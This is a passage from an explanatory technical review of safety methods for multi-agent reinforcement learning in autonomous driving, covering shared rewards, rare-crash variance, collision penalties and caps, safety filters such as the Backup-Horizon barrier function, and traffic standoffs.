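blended reward = cos φ · own reward + sin φ · neighbours' average

At φ = 0°, a car's reward depends only on its own points, and at 90° only on its neighbours' points. At −90°, its reward rises when its neighbours lose points. Suppose A loses 1 point by braking and C gains 3. If C is A's only neighbour, braking is worthwhile for A when 3 · sin φ > cos φ, which requires φ to be more than about 18°.

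Tuning φ by hand for every road would be laborious, so CoPO learns it. Each new car draws its φ from a bell curve initially centred on zero. The training program updates the policy with the blended rewards. It then estimates which small change to the bell curve would have made that update better for all the cars, and shifts the curve that way. In the experiments, the average φ gradually rose, so the cars gave more weight to their neighbours' rewards.

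The tests used five MetaDrive scenes that started with 10 to 40 cars. The table shows the share of cars that reached their goal, averaged over eight training runs.

| Reward used in training | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 71% | 60% | 83% | 72% | 61% |
| Neighbours' average only | 66% | 67% | 57% | 72% | 6% |
| Average of all cars | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
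| CoPO | 74% | 79% | 86% | 80% | 65% |

CoPO's clearest advantage is at the intersection, where the cars have to decide which goes first. Cars trained on their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked each other. At the roundabout, CoPO's 3-point gain is smaller than the variation between its training runs.

The row of zeros is surprising because Fang and colleagues trained successfully with one shared reward. The critic is a more likely explanation than fleet size, which can't account for all of the difference because the parking lot started with only ten cars. Fang and colleagues' critic received data about every vehicle, so it could link a change in the shared reward to a particular car's situation. The critics in CoPO each receive data about only one car's surroundings. Simply adding data about nearby cars may not help, though, since Peng and colleagues found that it made CoPO's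 training less stable.

They also replaced some of the cars with rule-based ones. With a quarter replaced, the selfish policies' success rate at the tollgate fell from 83% to 44%, while CoPO's stayed at 86%. But in the parking lot, CoPO's success rate fell from 65% to 39% when three quarters of the cars were rule-based. Even when CoPO drove every car, about one in five failed at the intersection, so sharing the reward sensibly is far from enough to make a fleet safe.

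### Crashes too rare to learn from

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that once a policy improves enough to make crashes very rare, no penalty can teach the car to avoid the remaining ones without making the learning signal too noisy to use.

Suppose a drive ends in a crash with probability p and a crash scores −r. Every other drive scores between −1 and 1, depending on how smooth and quick it was. Crashes lower the average score by p · r. If p · r is much smaller than 1, the policy can gain more from reckless driving than it loses through crashes. So r has to be larger than 1/p, and preferably much larger.

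Next, consider how much the score R varies from one drive to the next. The variance is the average of the squared score minus the square of the average score:

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

The crashes alone contribute p · r² to the first term. The average score can't be further from zero than p · r + (1 − p), which limits the second term. Therefore

Var(R) ≥ p · r² − (p · r + 1 − p)²

For a one-in-a-million crash, p is 0.000001 and r has to be at least a million. If r is exactly a million, the bound on the variance is 1,000,000 − 4, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 1,000 points. Good and mediocre ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. To measure the average score to within about 0.1 points, the program would need (1,000 / 0.1)², or a hundred million drives. Raising r to ten million, to make crashes matter more, would require a hundred times as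 many drives.

This means nearly all updates contain no crashes. If the program collects 4,096 drives for each update, only about one update in 240 includes a crash, and in that update a single score of −1,000,000 outweighs all the other scores. Subtracting the critic's estimate, as MAPPO does, doesn't solve the problem, because the critic has to learn from the same rare crashes. Any method that learns from the average score also needs about a million drives to collect one crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a target of one in a billion, which makes all these numbers far worse.

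They handle safety outside the learned part of the system. The learned part chooses "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to go before each other car, give way to it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then looks for a path that fits these desires, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another car's predicted path. They tried this on a double merge, where cars from two roads must swap sides within a short distance. They call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data, so the mathematics is the stronger part of the paper.

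Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty as a major obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. One response is to simulate so much driving that even rare crashes occur many times. At one incident per three million kilometres, Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of training would contain more than 500 incidents. But this requires a very fast simulator, and Sisask and colleagues note that photorealistic ones such as CARLA are too slow for training on that scale.

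Longer training also doesn't expose a policy to the kinds of crashes that never happen in self-play. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps with two rewards. One covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the other added terms such as comfort and staying aligned with the lane. Both policies had low collision rates when driving among copies of themselves, but neither coped well with traffic that followed a standard rule-based driving model. According to the paper, varying the reward weights between drivers, as Gigaflow does, is an effective remedy.

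Engineers can also deliberately make crashes more common in training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a second program that changes the paths of surrounding vehicles to make ordinary scenes dangerous. If that raises the crash probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a penalty of 100 has the same average effect as a penalty of a million had before, and the standard deviation drops from 1,000 points to about 10. But the cars then learn to drive in unusually hostile traffic. The paper warns that unrestricted attacks can leave the policy with no useful learning signal, so it becomes overcautious instead of learning to avoid accidents. The right level of difficulty also changes as the policy improves.

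However, the variance argument assumes that a drive with a near miss scores about the same as a drive with plenty of room. If cars lose points for near misses, they get useful feedback long before anything crashes.

### Penalties that act before a crash

The simplest early penalty depends on distance. It is zero beyond some threshold and rises to 1 as the distance falls to zero:

distance penalty = (threshold − distance) / threshold

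A second version replaces the distance with the time to collision, which is how long it would take the cars to hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. The third uses the barrier condition, which allows the safety margin h to shrink by at most a fraction λ per step. The penalty depends on how far the next margin falls short:

barrier penalty = ((1 − λ) · h(now) − h(next)) / threshold

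All three stay between 0 and 1. The table compares them for two cars on a straight road, with thresholds of 3 metres, 3 seconds and 0.2 metres. As before, the required clearance is 10 centimetres, λ is 0.2 and a step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Situation | Distance | Time to collision | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 m apart, same speed | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 m apart, closing at 5 m/s | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
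| 10.1 m apart, closing at 5 m/s | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The distance penalty is the same whether the cars are queueing safely or about to crash, so it discourages the short gaps needed at a busy junction. The time-to-collision penalty distinguishes the two cases, but with this threshold it also penalises a car that still has 10 metres in which to slow down. The barrier penalty applies only when the cars are closing too fast for the remaining gap.

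On a straight road at constant speed, the barrier penalty is much like a time-to-collision penalty with a short threshold, here about half a second. The two differ more when the cars brake or turn. Xu and Alrifaee calculate the next margin from the commands that both cars have just chosen, so a bad command lowers the reward before the distance has changed much. A time to collision calculated by assuming constant speed and direction leaves those commands out.

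In May 2026, Xu and Alrifaee compared the three penalties at a simulated four-way intersection with several lanes. The model-sized cars had a wheelbase of 16 centimetres and a top speed of 1 m/s. All the policies used the same progress reward and MAPPO settings. The distance and time-to-collision versions each had two thresholds, one for other cars and one for road edges, while the barrier version had one threshold for both. Xu and Alrifaee tried a range of values for each threshold and scored each policy over 60 seconds. A policy gained 1 point for every car that reached its exit, lost 1 point for every collision, and had a deduction for harsh acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes.

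| | Distance | Time to collision | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all settings | −2.8 | −2.3 | 7.2 |
| Best score | 4.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation between settings | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Filter correction needed by the best policy | 10.0% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The last row measures how strongly a safety filter based on the barrier condition would have corrected the policy's commands. The cars carried out the commands without these corrections.

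The barrier penalty's main benefit is that it's easier to tune. It scored well at every threshold the researchers tried, while many settings of the other two penalties led to negative scores. With the best settings for each, the time-to-collision penalty scored nearly as well. The averages depend on which values the researchers tried. The best barrier and time-to-collision thresholds were each the largest in their range, so a wider search might have improved both. As expected, a policy trained on the barrier condition needs little correction from a filter that checks the same condition.

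The score is lenient on collisions, because one completed trip makes up for one collision. Before the comfort deduction, a policy with nine completed trips and no collisions scores the same as one with fourteen completed trips and five collisions. Xu and Alrifaee report only the combined score, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty leads to the fewest collisions.

Engineers can also penalise a car for no longer having room to stop, which reflects physical danger more closely than any fixed distance does. Whichever penalty they choose, they still have to decide how large it should be compared with the penalty for a second of delay.

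### Capping collisions instead of pricing them

Constrained learning replaces this choice with a limit. The engineer sets a cap, say 0.01 collisions per drive, and the training program looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay under it:

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected collisions ≤ cap

A common way to do this is to keep a collision penalty but let the program adjust it:

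new penalty = old penalty + step size · (measured collisions − cap)

The penalty can't go below zero. Suppose it is 100, the cars average 0.03 collisions per drive, and the step size is 1,000. The penalty rises by 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 points to 120, and the risk that C should accept at the roundabout falls from 3% to 2.5%. If collisions later drop below the cap, the penalty falls and the cars take more risks. *CRLLK* (Easwaran, 2025) uses this approach for a single car that has to stay in its lane, with one adjustable weight for lane errors and another for collisions.

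A cap is easier to discuss than a penalty, because people who have never seen the reward function can understand "one collision per hundred drives". The method works worst with a cap of zero, which is the obvious choice for real traffic. Measured collisions can't be negative, so with a cap of zero the penalty can rise but never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cap of zero and therefore sets a maximum for the penalty. If collisions never stop completely, the penalty climbs to that maximum and stays there, so the engineer's choice of maximum becomes a choice of fixed penalty. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which methods of this type trained unstably and ended with poor policies when the cap was zero.

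In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) try to make training steadier near the cap. Their method gives a small bonus for staying below the cap, and the bonus gradually turns into a penalty as the policy crosses it. On single simulated robots, the method generally kept to the cap better than earlier ones. They also trained groups of ten cars in MetaDrive, at an intersection and in a parking lot. The total reward there was only comparable to that of MAPPO and another constrained method, and the paper gives no separate collision counts. The results are therefore little evidence that a cap makes a group of cars safer.

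A policy that stays within its cap can still crash on any given drive. A cap of 0.01 allows ten collisions in a thousand drives, whether they are spread evenly or all happen at the same difficult junction. Many methods also discount later collisions just as they discount later rewards, so a crash near the end of a drive counts for less than one at the start.

Rare crashes also make a policy's safety hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a policy crashes in fewer than one drive in a million, engineers would need about three million drives without a crash. With fewer drives, the measured crash rate may be zero by chance.

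Zhang and colleagues count every situation that meets the barrier condition as zero before taking the average, so good behaviour in one situation can't make up for a violation in another. Suppose a policy breaks the condition by 1 unit in one situation and meets it with 1 unit to spare in nine others. Without this change, the average violation is −0.8 and the policy passes. With it, the average is 0.1 and the policy fails. An average of exactly zero now means that violations have zero probability. The method reached safety rates near 100% on several simulated multi-agent tasks, using the same settings for all of them. But the program estimates the average from a limited number of simulated drives, so it can miss a dangerous situation that the cars haven't met.

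Ahmad and colleagues require every safety margin to stay at or above zero at every step of every drive, rather than using an average. They enforce this with a barrier-based controller and report a success rate of at least 95% in MetaDrive. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a cap with this requirement, because the system also chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. Still, its safety doesn't depend on having seen enough crashes in training, as it would with any reward or cap.

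## Adding a filter that stops unsafe commands

Rewards and caps make collisions rarer, but a trained policy can still issue a dangerous command. A safety filter, which some papers call a shield, checks each command before the car carries it out and changes any that would be unsafe. It works with any policy, including one that is already trained.

### Forbidding, replacing and adjusting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they deal with unsafe commands. Suppose car C is approaching the roundabout and its policy assigns a probability of 50% to cruising, 30% to speeding up and 20% to yielding. Speeding up would be unsafe.

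Action masking removes the unsafe option before the policy chooses. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, so cruising rises to 50/70, or 71%, and yielding to 29%. Masking is easy when the list of commands is short, because the program can test each one. It is much harder with continuous commands, because the program needs the whole range of safe speeds and steering angles in advance.

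In action replacement, the policy chooses a command, and the program replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a random safe command or a fallback such as braking. The program needs only one safe command, but that command may be very different from the one the policy chose.

Action projection replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and anything above 0.5 m/s² is unsafe, the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s².

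Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. All three prevented every safety violation, even during training. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. With projection, small rounding errors sometimes left the program without a solution, and the adjusted commands took the drone to the edge of the safe region, where few safe commands remained for the next step. The researchers advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable barrier function or planner.

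But their tests used only one machine at a time. In traffic, a car that brakes fully because its policy's speed command was slightly too high also disturbs the cars behind it, so small corrections are more useful there.

### Finding the nearest safe command

The policy of Xu and colleagues outputs a target speed and a steering angle. Their filter first converts these into the acceleration a* and steering rate ω* that would come closest to both targets within one step. It then looks for the acceleration a and steering rate ω that solve this problem:

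minimise 0.1 · (a − a*)² + (ω − ω*)²

subject to

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(now), for every safety margin h

−6 ≤ a ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ ω ≤ 1

Accelerations are in m/s² and steering rates in radians per second. Each nearby car and each road edge adds one barrier condition. The weights penalize a 1 m/s² change in acceleration as much as a 0.32 radians per second change in steering rate.

A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, or QP, and computers solve small ones very quickly. The real margins aren't linear in a and ω, because cars are rectangles that turn, so the filter replaces each constraint with a linear approximation around the policy's command.

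Suppose car C is driving straight, its policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², and the condition for car A reduces to a ≤ −1. The filter then brakes at 1 m/s² and leaves the steering unchanged. If steering slightly away from A also helps, the filter combines some braking with a little steering.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Now suppose C is driving at 12 m/s towards a stopped car, with steps of 0.1 seconds and λ = 0.5. C covers 1.2 metres per step. The barrier condition lets it use up half of its margin in each step, so C can keep its speed until the margin is down to 2.4 metres. But with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², stopping takes

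12² / (2 · 6) = 12 metres

The filter therefore lets C drive past the last point at which it could still have stopped.

If the margin is 3 metres, C may use up 1.5 metres in the next step and needs only 1.2, so the filter does nothing. That leaves a margin of 1.8 metres, of which C may use up only 0.9, and this would require a speed of 9 m/s. Full braking slows C by only 0.6 m/s per step, so no available command satisfies the condition and the QP has no solution. Even if C brakes fully, the margin falls to 0.66 metres and then to −0.42, and C hits the stopped car at almost 11 m/s.

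Lowering λ to 0.05 means C has to start slowing down at 24 metres, which its brakes can manage. But the same setting also keeps a car moving at 2 m/s at least 4 metres away, although it could stop within 35 centimetres. No single λ suits both fast and slow traffic, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance at which the condition takes effect grows only in proportion to it.

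A filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if it has a safe command now, it will have one at every later step. The one-step condition doesn't guarantee this.

### Checking the whole braking manoeuvre

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published a fix called the Backup-Horizon CBF. Its fallback is to brake as hard as possible while steering along the centre of the route. Stopping from 12 m/s this way takes about two seconds, or 20 steps.

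The filter predicts where every car would be at each step if all of them braked to a standstill, and calculates the safety margins at those positions. The smallest margin between two cars during this manoeuvre is their backup value, B. Each road edge also has a backup value. The filter has to check the whole manoeuvre because two cars crossing each other's path may be closest partway through and further apart once they have stopped.

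It then applies the barrier condition to B instead of the current margin:

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now)

To test a command, the filter assumes that the car carries it out for one step and brakes from then on.

Suppose C is again driving at 12 m/s, now with a margin of 15 metres to the stopped car. Stopping takes 12 metres, so B is 3 metres. With λ = 0.5, the filter lets B fall to 1.5 metres at the next step. If C keeps its speed, B falls by 1.2 metres to 1.8, so the filter does nothing. In the following step, B may fall only to 0.9 metres. Keeping the speed would bring it to 0.6, so the filter makes C brake gently, at about 1.5 m/s². If the policy keeps commanding 12 m/s, the braking increases over the next few steps towards 6 m/s², and C stops with a little of its margin left.

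### Letting each car decide alone

The gap between C and A depends on what both cars do. If each car used the whole permitted reduction in B, the total reduction would be twice what the condition allows. A central computer could choose both commands at once, but Xu and colleagues avoid needing one by splitting the allowance between the two cars.

From the states and routes that the cars broadcast, A and C each predict how both of them would brake, and they arrive at the same numbers. For each predicted moment, the room they may use up together is

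budget = predicted gap − required clearance − (1 − λ) · B

At the moment when the two cars are closest, the budget is λ · B. If B is 2 metres and λ is 0.5, they may use up 1 metre between them. C's share is

(f + 4.6) / (f + g + 9.2)

where f is how many metres A lies ahead of C, g is how many metres C lies ahead of A, and 4.6 metres is the length of a car. If A is 10 metres straight ahead of C, then f = 10 and g = 0. C's share is 14.6 / 19.2, or 76%, and A gets the other 24%. C gets more because it is the one closing in, while A could hardly use a larger share.

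Each car measures how much further its corners would move towards the other car than if it braked. Both measure this along the same line, the direction that best separates the two predicted rectangles. C is allowed up to 0.76 metres of this extra movement and A up to 0.24 metres, so the total can't exceed 1 metre. Any other split of that metre would be just as safe.

A can't use C's share even when C doesn't need it, so the filter rejects some pairs of commands that would have been safe together.

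### The proof and its assumptions

The proof assumes that every backup value is at least zero, which means all the cars could brake to a stop without breaking a margin. It has three steps.

1. Braking is always permitted. If all the cars brake, they follow the prediction that the filter has already made. The next backup value is the minimum over the rest of the same prediction, so it can't be smaller than the current one.
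2. Every permitted command keeps the backup values at zero or above, since (1 − λ) · B can't be negative when B isn't. The next position is safe too, because the prediction includes it.
3. The next step therefore starts from the same situation, and the argument repeats for as long as the cars drive.

With the split budget, a car that brakes uses none of its share, so it can always brake, whatever permitted commands the other cars choose at the same moment. Braking also satisfies the conditions for all neighbours, so those conditions can't contradict one another.

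The QP uses approximations, so its answer may be slightly wrong. The filter checks the answer against the exact conditions. If the answer fails, the filter corrects the QP and solves it again, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the car brakes for that step.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The cars move exactly as the bicycle equations predict, and their brakes deliver the full deceleration. No car can accelerate harder than it can brake.
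- All the cars could still brake safely at the start, and this remains true whenever another car joins.
- Every vehicle on the road belongs to the fleet, runs the filter, and reports its true state, route, size and limits.
- Every message arrives complete and without delay.
- The guarantee covers only the moments at which the filter runs. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres between two of them.

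Full cooperation and perfect messages are the hardest of these to meet in ordinary traffic, but braking also matters. If a wet road reduces the deceleration from 6 to 4 m/s², stopping from 12 m/s takes 18 metres instead of 12, and C ends up 6 metres further along than the filter predicted. Krasowski and colleagues add that such a proof requires accurate perception, since the filter relies entirely on data from sensors and messages.

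The filter is also stricter than it needs to be. It considers only braking along the route, so it rules out situations in which a car could still escape by swerving.

### Model predictive shielding

An older method, model predictive shielding, makes almost the same check but replaces the command instead of adjusting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes the version for a single machine. The program simulates one step under the learned policy, followed by the fallback. If the fallback still works from there, the state is recoverable and the machine carries out the policy's command. Otherwise it carries out the fallback. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of braking, where a state is recoverable only if there is enough distance left to stop.

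The simplest filter treats all the cars as one machine, so they all brake whenever one of them has a problem. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead switches cars to braking one at a time. Suppose a fleet has three cars, A, B and C, and C is about to hit an obstacle. The program switches C to braking and simulates again. If B would now run into C from behind, B has to brake as well, but A can drive on. If the program can't find a safe combination this way, every car brakes.

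They tested this with three or four simulated robots among three or four obstacles, over 500 episodes. With four robots and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept a robot safe less than half of the time. Both kinds of shield prevented every collision. Robots that switched individually reached their goals far more often than robots that all stopped together, in many cases by a factor of ten. With three robots, almost as many reached their goals as without a shield, but with four, far fewer did, probably because the robots got in each other's way and braked so often. The comparison slightly favors robots without a shield, because they could collide and still count as reaching their goals.

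The safety proof for *MAMPS* uses the same step-by-step argument as the proof for the Backup-Horizon CBF, and it needs an exact model of how the robots move. *MAMPS* also needs a central program that controls all the robots. With λ = 1, the Backup-Horizon CBF applies the same test of whether the next state is recoverable, but then changes the command to the nearest one that passes.

### Sixty runs per filter

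Xu and colleagues compared their filter with others on ten policies that they had deliberately stopped training early, so that the cars drove fast and collided often. The simulated maps were a roundabout with 16 cars and an intersection with 12. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, for a total of 60 runs and 14 hours of driving per filter, summed over all cars.

In the table, a run loses the guarantee if, at any step, the cars could no longer all brake to a stop without breaking a margin. The table gives fallbacks per 1,000 decisions by a single car.

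| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 | Throughput (cars/s) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One-step condition, same geometry | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Backup filter with fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| Backup-Horizon with a simpler split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 ms |
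| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| Backup-Horizon, centralised | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

All five one-step filters in the study had collisions, and each collision followed a step in which no command satisfied the conditions. The filter in the "same geometry" row differs from the full method only in looking one step ahead, so the short horizon caused its collisions. Another variant kept the long horizon but described the cars less exactly, as rounded capsules. It had no collisions and its guarantee still held, but it fell back about twice as often as the full method.

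The simpler split shows why the two cars need to measure along the same line. In that version, each car checks its distance from the other's braking prediction, which is a poor measure of the real gap when both cars depart from their predictions. In the four runs that lost the guarantee, the filter could no longer rule out a collision, though none occurred.

The centralised version brought no benefit, although it can evaluate all the commands together. When a pair of cars fails the exact check, the centralised version makes both brake, while in the decentralised version each car decides only for itself.

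Model predictive shielding was just as safe and almost as good for throughput, but it braked fully about once in 15 decisions, compared with once in 300. Passengers and any driver following close behind would notice that.

The zeros are weak evidence about real cars. The simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filter uses for its predictions, so the tests mainly confirm that the program behaves as proved. Xu and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, although they tuned each one's settings.

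### Why throughput rose

The filter raised throughput from 0.87 to 1.20 cars per second, even though it mostly slows cars down, because throughput counts only completed trips. When a car collides, the simulator takes it off the road and restarts it, so the interrupted trip never counts. With the filter, a car may lose a second or two by braking, but it reaches its exit.

The gain therefore depends on how badly the policies drove without the filter. A policy that almost never crashes has few lost trips to recover, and a filter could easily slow it down. The gain also depends on λ. The cars had no collisions with λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, but at 0.1 the filter intervened so early that throughput fell to 1.02.

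On a real road, crashed cars would also block the junction for everyone else, which the simulation doesn't model. In a separate comparison, though, the filtered cars got through a roundabout faster than recorded human drivers.

### Using the same condition as a reward

A filter corrects a bad policy's commands but doesn't improve the policy itself. Xu and colleagues therefore also used the backup value during training, as a penalty for commands that would break the condition.

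Suppose C is driving at 12 m/s with a margin of 11 metres to a stopped car. A one-step penalty is zero, because C uses up only a small part of its margin per step. But C needs 12 metres to stop, so B is −1 metre. B stays at −1 if C brakes fully and falls to −2.2 if it keeps its speed. To get the penalty, the program divides the shortfall by 2.8 metres, the most that the margin between two cars can shrink in one step at the speed limit. C's penalty is 0.36 if it brakes and 0.79 if it doesn't, so it learns to brake long before a collision is close.

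The researchers trained ten policies with each of three penalties, five on the roundabout and five on the intersection. They then tested each policy without a filter, on its own map and on the other one.

| Penalty in training | Own map: collisions per km | Own map: throughput | Unseen map: collisions per km | Unseen map: throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
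| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Backup-Horizon | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

On familiar roads, the longer horizon prevented most collisions with almost no loss of throughput. The one-step barrier did only slightly better than the time-to-collision penalty on those roads and did worse on the unseen map. Its main advantage in Xu and Alrifaee's earlier comparison was that it was easy to tune.

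The results on the map the policies hadn't trained on are the stronger argument for a filter. Even the best policies collided more than once every two kilometres there, so the good driving behaviour they had learned carried over only in part.

### Fine-tuning with the filter switched on

A policy can adapt to a new road by training there, but in ordinary training it collides as it learns. Xu and colleagues further trained each of the ten unsafe policies from the filter test on both maps, with the filter correcting every command. Each of the 20 training runs covered about 5.7 hours of simulated traffic.

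The simulator carries out the corrected command, while MAPPO records the one that the policy drew. This creates a problem for learning. If the filter turns ten different reckless commands into the same gentle braking, they all earn the same reward, and the policy can't learn which of them was least bad. The researchers therefore subtract points for each correction:

penalty = 0.3 · (change in acceleration / 13.9 + change in steering rate / 0.61)

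If the filter changes an acceleration of 3 m/s² to full braking at 6 m/s², the change is 9 m/s² and the car loses about 0.19 points. The policy scores higher if it proposes commands that the filter doesn't change.

No car collided during these 20 training runs. During training without a filter, cars collided 2.29 times per kilometre with the time-to-collision penalty and 0.96 times with the Backup-Horizon penalty. With the filter off, the policies from these runs reached 0.04 collisions per kilometre, the figure given in the first section. Further training without a filter, using the time-to-collision penalty, only reduced the rate to 0.59.

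When the filter was on, it now changed 6.1% of commands, down from 13.7%, and fallbacks dropped from 3.1 to 0.23 per 1,000 decisions.

Like policies trained with the Backup-Horizon filter, those trained with model predictive shielding ended at 0.04 collisions per kilometre and had none during training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining a reliable filter with a penalty for corrections. Training with the Backup-Horizon penalty and no filter made the policies about as safe in the end, but only after many collisions, so this method is acceptable only in a simulator.

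### Learning the barrier function

The methods so far require equations for how the cars move. Zhang, So and colleagues, whose training method counts each violation separately, avoid this by learning the barrier function. They prove that for any fixed policy, the function that gives the worst future violation from each situation is a valid barrier function. The backup value applies the same idea to one policy, braking to a stop, and the filter calculates it by prediction. Zhang, So and colleagues instead train a neural network on simulated experience to estimate the worst violation. The network takes in only nearby agents, so the number of agents can change.

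Their proof applies to the true worst violation, not to a network's estimate of it, so the safety rates near 100% in their simulations are not guaranteed. If the network misjudges an unusual situation, no other check will catch the mistake.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had a learned fallback and had to avoid walls and pillars. One filter relied on a network's estimate of whether the robot was safe. The other simulated the proposed command followed by the fallback, and accepted the command only if the robot would come to a safe stop. The network-based filter allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. The simulation-based filter allowed none in any of its runs. So the fallback can be learned, as long as an accurate simulation checks it every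 time.

If engineers instead learn the equations of motion from data, the guarantee weakens to a probabilistic one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and accepts states from which the fallback would succeed with high probability.

| Method | What it relies on | What it guarantees |
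|---|---|---|
| One-step barrier filter | Equations of motion | Safety only while a permitted command exists |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact equations, a working fallback | Safety at every step, sometimes through full braking |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | The same, plus perfect messages and full cooperation | Safety at every step, with small corrections and no central computer |
| Shielding with a learned model | Data and a sound estimate of its uncertainty | Safety with high probability |
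| Learned barrier function | Simulated experience | Nothing beyond the measured safety rate |

### When the filter finds no solution

Weak brakes are only one reason a filter may run out of safe commands. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that a collision among three robots can be unavoidable even while the barrier value for every pair is positive. This can happen when two robots approach a third from opposite sides. The condition for each pair assumes that the middle robot can use all its braking for that pair, but that robot can't back away from both others at once.

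The practical effect was visible in a simulated warehouse with 8 to 32 robots, where people walked around ignoring the robots. In 98% of the cases without a solution, the robot could have met each condition separately but not all of them together. Depending on the scenario, 20% to 70% of the 40-second runs contained a violation of a required distance, and each violation came within a second of such a conflict. Most violations were shallow, with a median deepest intrusion of 10% to 17% of the required distance.

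The Backup-Horizon CBF avoids these conflicts because it tests every pair against the same joint braking manoeuvre. It can do this only because every car takes part in the manoeuvre, which the people in the warehouse wouldn't do.

When no command meets all the safety constraints, a filter still has to send one, and many tell the car to brake. This is usually sensible, but by then braking isn't guaranteed to keep the car safe.

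### Constant corrections and dependence on the filter

A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing the same unsafe command. For example, C's policy commands it to enter the roundabout, the filter brakes, the gap grows slightly, and the policy repeats the command. Oh and colleagues describe how such repeated overrides make a machine jerk back and forth, which they call chattering. Training with the filter on reduces the problem, as does penalizing the policy for corrections. In the drone experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, this penalty gave the best results with both replacement and projection.

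But a policy trained this way can come to depend on its filter. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues trained a warehouse policy with the filter on and penalised it whenever the filter corrected it. The policy ran into situations without a solution 18% to 41% less often, but with the filter removed, it violated a safety distance in every run. Xu and colleagues' policies, however, drove almost without collisions on their own. The difference may come from the task, since the warehouse policy could only make limited changes to a simple controller that heads straight for its goal. A penalty for corrections doesn't guarantee that a policy becomes safe by itself, so engineers have to test it with the filter off.

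Researchers disagree on whether this dependence is a fault. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained and used with the same ideal filter can perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. An ideal filter prevents every failure and intervenes only when a command would make a later failure unavoidable. On this view, training can focus on efficient driving and leave safety to the filter. *FAITH* (2026) follows this approach and puts no safety term in the policy's reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy learns to work with that particular filter.

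The argument is convincing as long as the filter works. In a fleet, a lost message or an uncooperative driver can remove the guarantee without warning, leaving nothing to keep the cars apart if the policy never learned to keep its distance. It seems wiser to train the policy as if the filter might fail, even if that means giving up some speed.

Even a filter that works perfectly makes only the smallest change needed to make the current command safe, without checking whether the cars will still be able to move a few seconds later. Zhang, So and colleagues warn that this can end in a standoff, where every car is safe but none can move.

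## Keeping traffic moving when every car is cautious

Suppose parked vans leave only one lane open for 20 metres of a street. Cars A and C reach opposite ends at the same moment and speed. Both run the same policy behind the same safety filter. The two cars get identical observations, so both networks output the same command.

If the command is to wait, both cars wait, and since neither car's observation changes, the next command is also to wait. If the command is to drive, both cars enter and the filters have to brake them. Each car needs 2.1 metres to stop from 5 m/s at 6 m/s², so they stop nose to nose somewhere in the middle.

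This standstill doesn't violate the Backup-Horizon filter's guarantee. The proof guarantees that every car has a safe command at every step, and standing still is a safe command. In Xu and colleagues' model, a car's minimum speed is zero, so A and C can't back out either.

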